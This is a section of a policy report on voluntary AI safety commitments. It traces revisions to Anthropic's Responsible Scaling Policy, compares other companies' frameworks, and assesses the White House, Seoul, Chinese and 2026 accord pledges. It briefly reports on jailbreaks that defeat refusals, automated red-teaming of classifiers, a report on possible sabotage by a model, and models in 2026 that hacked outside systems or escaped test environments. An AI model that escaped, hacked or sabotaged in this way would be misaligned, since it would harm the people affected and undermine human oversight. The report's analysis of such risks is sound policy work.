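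The two systems differ most clearly in how a refusal affects them. Under New START, one government's refusal was enough to end the data exchange, because the other had promised its data only in return. Countries file their biological reports regardless of what others do, and 63 countries filed every year from 2020 to 2025, through a pandemic and a war between members. But those countries disclosed much less than a government does when it lets a rival inspect its missiles.

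## Have AI companies' safety frameworks become stricter?

Each version of an AI company's safety framework is in effect a new pledge, so comparing versions shows whether the pledges have become stricter. Nobody requires a new version to go further than the old one. The longest series comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which published the first framework in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Over that period, Anthropic weakened its promises about when it would stop building its models, although it told the public more about their dangers.

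Ambition and transparency need separate scores, because a company can become more transparent by publishing a detailed account of a danger without promising to do anything more about it.

### The original promise to pause

Early versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 was for models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left the higher ones mostly blank, planning to fill them in later. If a model was about to need the next level and the safeguards weren't ready, the company would pause. As late as May 2025, the summary of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called it a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place.

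The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

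The wider exception made the pledge to pause conditional. But the exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pledge was unconditional.

### A missed deadline and a longer one

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the policy. The change log on its website lists four ways in which it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026).

| What went wrong | What Anthropic did about it |
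|---|---|
| It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit | Extended the limit to six months |
| It replaced some specified tests without updating the policy | Clarified the rule |
| Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Began to track such gaps |
| Tests in one field weren't designed to leave the required safety margin | Dropped the fixed margin |

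Anthropic intended the safety margin to provide warning before a model trained with up to six times as much effective computation could reach a threshold, but it concluded that the science of testing was too immature to support such a precise figure.

The three-day delay probably did no harm, and Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily. Anthropic also had a reason for the longer interval between tests, since testing every three months had pushed its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But in three of the four cases it changed the rule, so its compliance would have looked better the next year even if its testing had stayed the same.

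The 2024 version was stricter in other ways. It added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research and required written reports on models' abilities and safeguards. But a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer trigger stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing and faster preparation.

In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also stopped promising to have the tests for each safety level ready one level in advance.

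### Narrower security in May 2025

Anthropic's level 3 security standard is meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights. Until May 2025, the only insiders it explicitly excluded from the threats it covers were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. That month, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It also used the level 3 safeguards for the first time that month.

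Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's refusals, than through theft by an employee. This argument is reasonable for amateurs with biological weapons. Still, Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it first had to meet it, when a company has the most to gain from an easier standard.

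Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic on the policy and later led its rewrite, is more sympathetic. He recalls that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered sophisticated employees, and he thinks stopping such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available.

### What changed in version 3.0

The biggest revision, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026. It has one column for what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals and another for what the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't commit to the industry column by itself.

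The two columns differ a good deal. For models that could help a team of experts create a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as level 3, apply them to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The standard in the industry column is a strong argument that even a well-funded group couldn't get round the safeguards or steal the weights, which would probably require security that could stop most state-backed thieves. Anthropic had previously presented some measures of this kind as its own commitments.

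In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced two kinds of document:

- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months it publishes an assessment of the overall risk from its models, including some that only its own staff use, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Outside experts must review some of these reports.
- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This sets public goals, many with dates, for security and other safety work. Anthropic grades its own progress and calls them "not hard commitments".

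Version 3.0 also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern models that could dramatically speed up AI research.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
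3. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay.

Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if its rivals are careful or far behind.

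The default matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which it expects to happen often. A single careless competitor is also enough to cancel the second commitment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described American AI companies as rarely more than a few months apart. When companies are that close, neither promise to delay would apply if even one of them were careless or secretive.

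### Why Anthropic gave up the pause

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change.

First, Anthropic's thresholds had turned out to be much harder to apply than it expected. Its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

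Second, Anthropic had hoped that models reaching a threshold would persuade governments to act. Governments instead became more interested in competitiveness and growth.

Third, one company may be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has concluded that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it stopped and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

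Anthropic also credited the old policy with some successes. Having to meet level 3 had pushed the company to build better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require such documents.

Karnofsky agrees with most of this but puts more weight on how the old policy affected people inside the company. By his account, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Meeting Level 3 had been difficult but possible, and the effort got busy departments to work together. Level 4 was so daunting that staff could only try things that were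 unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope for the best.

He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models hadn't reached a threshold, because the opposite conclusion could have been very damaging to the company. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result, but penalties can create this kind of pressure in any review.

Karnofsky thinks that in the political climate of early 2026 a pause would have made Anthropic look deluded and helped its rivals raise money and hire, rather than sounding an alarm. He doesn't rule out a pause in future, but he doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances in advance. He also thought it better to change the policy early and on principle than to drop it when it became inconvenient.

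### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first and then warmed to it. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third option, because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also value the Risk Reports, since no other leading company explained in such a structured way why it was going ahead. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

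But they think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but disclosing high risk in a Risk Report probably won't. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without also becoming more open. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to leave out of its public reports.

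Harsher critics argue that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding, benefited from the resulting trust, and then played down how firm the promise had been. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression but points out that it had always kept the right to revise the policy. Still, a footnote that allows exceptions isn't much of a defence when the first-page summary describes a commitment not to train or deploy.

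The argument from honesty is good for promises that no company could keep alone, but weaker for those Anthropic could have kept. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain even its level 3 protections. A promise to pause in that case would have been much easier to keep than the old one.

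Relations with the critics have since worsened. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared in November 2026 that the company was not a safe AI lab. Their complaints go beyond the policy and include that Anthropic has pushed the industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

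### Four smaller revisions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

Some changes strengthened oversight. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic agreed to disclose every redaction in the public reports. But it also stopped showing the full reports to every employee with ordinary clearance, though at least 200 employees must still see them. Employees who saw the full reports could have objected if the public version left out too much.

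The threshold for new biological weapons became harder to meet in one way and easier in another. A model used to meet it by significantly helping a team of experts. Since May, a model has had to replace scientific expertise that perhaps only a few hundred people in the world have. But the weapon now only has to be comparable to COVID-19, rather than far worse.

Anthropic has changed the threshold for automated AI research most often.

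| Version | A model meets the threshold if |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 (lower of two) | It could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic |
| 3.0, February 2026 | It could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018–2024, into one |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI |

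Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold in version 3.0, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, the company had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, hadn't crossed the threshold, but added that it was getting harder to be confident about this. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that its models were pursuing goals of their own. To its credit, Anthropic still published a report on how Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work.

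The July wording also makes clear that the threshold isn't met when AI's help only offsets a slowdown, even if AI is doing much of the work. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the speed of AI progress but help from AI doubles it again, progress continues at its old pace. Anthropic's reasoning is that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration.

It can still be hard to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

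METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. This differs somewhat from the doubling in the policy's July definition, which covers AI abilities in general and compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

| Anthropic's version | Tightened | Loosened | Made more transparent |
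|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for AI research | Less frequent tests, wider exception to the pause | Reports on abilities and safeguards |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for state weapons programmes | No duty to prepare the next level's tests early | – |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | Security standard excludes more insiders | – |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Duty to try to match better safeguards of similar cost | Pause dropped, stronger security only recommended | Risk Reports and Roadmap |
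| 3.1–3.4, April–July 2026 | Trust can request outside review | Fewer staff see full reports | Redactions disclosed |

### A delay that no pledge required

Although Anthropic had dropped the pause nine months earlier, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and the model's behaviour. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes him as saying that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks.

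Anthropic had also delayed models at other times. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers were good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

As far as the announcement shows, the framework required none of this. Since April, Anthropic had stated more clearly that it could pause whenever it thought best, and in November it did. A company can do more than it pledges, just as China built wind and solar power faster than it had promised under the Paris Agreement. This supports Karnofsky's view that a binding promise isn't the only thing that makes a company careful.

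Six weeks is a small test, though, since the old policy might have required a pause of years. Anthropic had also made no promise that outsiders could hold it to, and it alone will decide in January whether its safeguards are good enough. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors didn't mind, but one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence.

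Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, according to Nolan. The difference suggests that Amodei thinks a company can wait much longer when its rivals have to wait too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's voluntary measures first steps that the company hopes to formalise. The measures weren't yet part of its framework on 2 December, when its policy page still listed the July version as current (Anthropic, 2026).

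### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large companies have also made some of their promises depend on what their rivals do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards would also have to remain stronger than the rival's.

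These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 exception, mainly because OpenAI would have to tell the public. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

Google DeepMind took a similar approach a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In its February 2025 framework, it described some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether other companies also adopted them.

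Meta's framework also depends on what rivals release, though less obviously. METR quotes Meta as basing its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already gives the same help, Meta could argue that its own doesn't uniquely enable anything. For biological weapons, OpenAI instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. These fixed comparisons stay equally strict whatever rivals release, while Meta's threshold could become less strict with each new model.

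xAI's numerical scores should make its pledges easier to check. But its framework describes them as thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", and a reviewer can't easily catch a company breaking a promise about what it may do.

The companies have also disagreed about which dangers to cover. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks, and a few months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Anthropic left nuclear and radiological weapons out of version 3.0 of its framework. A common minimum would have to start with chemical and biological weapons, which nearly all the leading companies still cover.

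The number of companies with safety frameworks has grown faster than the frameworks' strictness. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks, all with capability thresholds. By December 2025 there were twelve, and those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds. Cohere's framework mostly covers more ordinary harms, such as malware and discrimination.

METR also found that the companies' promises to stop were uneven. Six of the twelve companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had conditions for halting both the development and the release of a model. Five had conditions for only one of these, and Cohere had neither. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework. Two months later Anthropic dropped its general promise, so it now belongs among the six mainly because of the commitments about competitors.

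### Progression, ratchet or unravelling?

Only transparency has steadily increased at Anthropic. The Roadmap comes closest to a rule that ambition must increase, because the company sets new goals when it meets old ones and tries not to weaken a goal just because it is falling short. In April 2026, for example, it met its goal of launching a set of experimental security projects and replaced it with more detailed goals.

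In October, Anthropic completed another goal early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons classifiers. The goal was for the system to do this at least as well as all the outside experts Anthropic pays to do it. This is progress on a demanding task, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

Karnofsky's account also contains direct evidence of the ratchet effect. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known that people would treat any later loosening as dishonourable. The Roadmap's goals are therefore meant to be achievable. Players in Gallier and Sturm's laboratory game were similarly cautious when they couldn't lower their contributions later. But Anthropic could lower its pledge, and it did, although criticism made doing so unpleasant.

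Competition better explains the biggest change. Anthropic gave its rivals' likely behaviour as a central reason for no longer promising to pause, and by then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their commitments depend on what other companies do. Promises about future models have weakened most. The safeguards already in use have largely survived, and some have spread. For example, several companies now use classifiers to block help with biological weapons.

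The record partly supports the hopeful view of pledge and review. As its supporters predicted, good practices have spread and governments have written some of them into law. But Anthropic's framework lost its most demanding promise as the thresholds drew near, rather than becoming stricter.

The laboratory games suggest a different remedy, a minimum that each party accepts only if the others do too. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards is partly an offer of this kind, but nothing obliges other companies to accept it.

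## Has anyone reviewed the summit and White House commitments?

AI developers have also made promises jointly, at summits and at the White House. Outsiders have reviewed some of these, but no government seems to have published an assessment of which companies kept their promises. Later rounds have mostly added signatories or covered other topics, and the same companies have seldom been asked to commit to more.

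| Commitments | Companies | What they agreed to publish | Who has checked | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 16 | Reports on their models' abilities, limits and risks | University researchers | More companies, same eight promises |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 20 | A safety framework | Two nonprofits | More companies, same text |
| China, December 2024 | 17 | Information about their models' abilities and limits | Nobody, as far as is known | None known |
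| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 | A timetable for safety controls | Nobody yet | Deadlines added in December |

### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The first set came from President Biden's White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same issues. Biden's executive order on AI has since been cancelled, but the commitments were never withdrawn.

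The September version was slightly broader. The July promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available from anyone, such as GPT-4, while the September promises covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. So if a company behind its rivals released an improved model that was still weaker than GPT-4, only the September version would have applied.

The White House set up no way to monitor the companies' voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to monitor them from outside.

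1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the wording of the commitments themselves. Weight security, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access.
2. They collected what each company had published about its own practices by the end of 2024.
3. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 if they didn't. With 16 companies, this made 480 scores.

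The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies that signed early also tended to score higher.

Weight security had by far the lowest average score, at 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere. If the three weight-security indicators count equally, the other five companies together earned 8 of 15 possible points.

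A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The same commitments also applied to companies with very different businesses, some of which developed hardly any models and so had few weights to protect.

The method can also produce scores that are too high. Wang and colleagues left out leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly so that every company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. A company could therefore earn a point for describing its tests even if the tests were careless. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's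 models began hacking outside systems. A score based only on company documents would probably miss a failure like that.

The scores also don't measure what the commitments changed, because a company that already tested its models got a point for continuing to do so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did and helping readers judge whether they would have done it anyway. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence would count as success, and to set different requirements for companies that do different work.

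### What companies promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific about severe risks. The text has three "outcomes":

1. **Managing risk.** Companies assess the risks from their models before and after release, set thresholds for severe risks they would consider intolerable, and explain how they will stay below them. If they can't, they promise not to develop or release the model at all.
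2. **Accountability.** Companies assign people and resources to keeping these promises, and keep their internal rules under review.
3. **Transparency.** Companies publish how they are carrying out the first two parts, unless this would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They share more detail with trusted bodies such as their home governments, and explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, "if at all".

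The last phrase means that a company can keep the promise by explaining that no outsiders take part. The exception for commercial secrets is hard to check, since readers can't judge whether a company should have published information they haven't seen.

The UK government's list of signatories has grown from 16 to 20. The government last added names on 7 February 2025. The frameworks were due at the Paris summit, which opened three days later.

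### Who met the February 2025 deadline?

Some companies did little more than the minimum. xAI published only a draft in time for the summit and then missed its own three-month target for finishing it.

In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR compared twelve frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The comparison didn't include the signatories IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, or the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of these eight may have internal policies or documents that METR didn't count as frameworks, but the signatories had promised to publish a framework.

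About 60% of the signatories had clearly kept the promise that is easiest to check. The figure drops to 45% if a framework must also include a capability threshold to count, since three of the twelve frameworks lacked one. That test may be too strict, because under the Seoul text companies agreed to set risk thresholds and can define them in other ways.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, published a report card on the first day of the Paris summit. It graded companies on their written policies and, where it could find evidence, on what they had done. It found both compliance and quality much worse than it had hoped. It also warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, since they were one group's opinion.

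The report card criticized escape clauses, among other things. Meta, for example, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as this was "commercially practicable". The report card is meant to separate promises like that from firm ones, which a simple count of frameworks can't do. Two careful graders could still disagree about how much a clause weakens a promise.

### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

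Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Seven months later, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed similar commitments, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The companies promised to test their models for severe threats, disclose the models' abilities and limits, and set up teams responsible for safety. Some of the wording matches the Seoul text exactly.

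The largest difference is that the Seoul commitments are mainly about red lines and what a company does if its model crosses one. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a separate promise on open-source models, which many Chinese companies release. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show support for the industry.

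The Chinese commitments have closer links to the state. The think tank that announced them belongs to China's industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that organised them. The same alliance produced a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020 that Singer describes as a basis for later Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Wildeford hopes voluntary practice will become law in this way. That prospect may give Chinese companies a reason to take a pledge seriously even if nobody publishes scores, but it may equally give them a reason to keep the pledge weak, as the ratchet effect would predict.

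Together, the two sets of commitments covered most of the companies building powerful models at the time. But they don't form a single system, because nobody compares the Chinese companies' performance with that of the others.

### Were the promises followed up in Paris and New Delhi?

At the Paris summit in February 2025, governments concentrated on a declaration about inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration included no request for companies to produce a second, stricter round of safety frameworks, although the summit was the obvious occasion to compare the new frameworks and ask for better ones. Singer had hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul commitments there and publish their own frameworks.

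The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further from the Seoul agenda. Its declaration emphasised transparency, better performance in more languages and the use of real-world data to understand AI's effects, according to Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*. Companies made voluntary commitments on similar subjects, such as sharing anonymous statistics about how people use their models. A company could keep all of these commitments without making its safety framework stricter, though they may be useful and matter a good deal to countries whose languages AI companies have neglected.

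Each host has been free to choose new priorities, so the summits haven't worked as successive rounds of one process. An AI company that attends another summit doesn't have to account for the promises it made at the previous one, whereas a government that returns to the UN's human rights review has to address the recommendations it accepted last time.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, promised after the New Delhi summit to track what participants had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. It plans to do this in time for the next summit, in Geneva in 2027. The tracker could supply the missing record, but companies that made the commitments also take part in the organisation's work. Microsoft and Google DeepMind staff, for example, spoke at its New Delhi event. The tracker would be more useful if it published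 its evidence so that others could check the scores.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7 has come closest to regular reporting. In 2023 its members agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, as part of the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme for the code. Organisations answer a common questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content, among other subjects, and the OECD publishes the answers.

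Twenty organisations reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Several of the others don't build frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of participation by the companies that matter most.

Companies are easier to compare when they answer the same questions than when they publish frameworks in twelve different formats. The scheme also expects organisations to update their answers, which lets readers notice changes. But the OECD doesn't verify the answers or judge whether the practices are good enough. The scheme resembles the yearly biological weapons forms in this respect, except that anyone can read the OECD reports.

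### The White House accord of September 2026

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or escaped from test environments. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

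1. **Controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It should also ensure that models don't hack into systems.
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls are working.
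4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the other three layers and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The accord has much more on checking than the 2023 commitments. But the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, don't mention theft of model weights, the area where companies scored worst. The findings go to each company's own board, with no stated duty to publish them.

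The accord also has fewer signatories. Five of the six had signed in 2023, but eleven others from that earlier group did not join. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but their companies didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated the draft beforehand, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. This is a fairly pure form of self-regulation, since one of the companies proposed the rules for all of them.

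At first the accord had no penalties or dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and appointed four officials to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that would oversee AI policy. Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that the task force has no legal authority.

The task force has nevertheless put some pressure on companies. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned in October that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or inadequate fixes. One leader is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other problems. Two officials also run a working group on the accord, which the 2023 commitments never had. The task force has 120 days, ending on 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

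### The December deadlines

On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a timetable for technical safety controls |
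| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

This is the clearest case so far of the same companies accepting stricter terms in a second round, and it took only nine weeks. Some of the promises are also easy to check because they have dates. For example, by January 1 anyone will be able to ask a company who its auditor is.

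However, the deadlines are mostly for setting things up. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company that hires an auditor on 31 December keeps the promise even if the auditor produces no findings for two years. The companies write their own minimum standards, and they will only "aim to" hold the board meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

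### Is self-policing enough?

Trump mainly defends the accord by arguing that the companies understand the need to police themselves and that the government shouldn't stifle a technology in which the United States leads. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) also quote Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, who thinks the accord balances regulation with room to innovate, including room to find better safety methods. This is close to Sabel and Victor's argument for learning before fixing the rules.

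Zuckerberg presented the accord as a start that the whole industry could accept, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it only a start. By Basu's account, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The disagreement matters because a modest first pledge is much easier to defend if someone intends to ask for another.

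Critics doubt that the companies' interests match the public's. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objects to relying so heavily on self-policing when failures will do more harm as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center goes further and argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies can reduce the danger, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. The chemical industry's record partly supports this argument, since Responsible Care did not visibly reduce pollution, which mostly harmed people outside the industry.

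Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord includes. Many Americans seem to want more. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm.

The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills from members of Congress that would go well beyond the accord. All three would set up a regulator with a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None has passed, and most of the strictest bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. But the possibility of a law gives companies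 a reason to show that voluntary checks can work.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The accord covers only American companies. Britain wants an international agreement, and on 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

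- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly to governments and the public.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third aims would add the reporting and review that the Seoul commitments lack. The proposal doesn't yet specify who would choose the experts, what would happen after a bad report, or whether countries and companies would later have to make stronger promises. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, plans to publish more detailed standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

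The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes a letter in which the institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the G20 leaders meet in November 2027 to act.

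Getting the important countries to agree may take even longer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so either could block the compact or insist on weaker wording. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which overlaps with Burnham's second aim. But when reporters asked Trump about working with China on AI, he said America was ahead and asked, "Why would I want to do anything?"

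Britain can begin some of the checking without a G20 agreement. Burnham has made the AI Security Institute's expertise available to other governments and has offered AI companies independent tests by the institute, though companies can decline them for now.

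## Who checks the companies, and what follows a breach?

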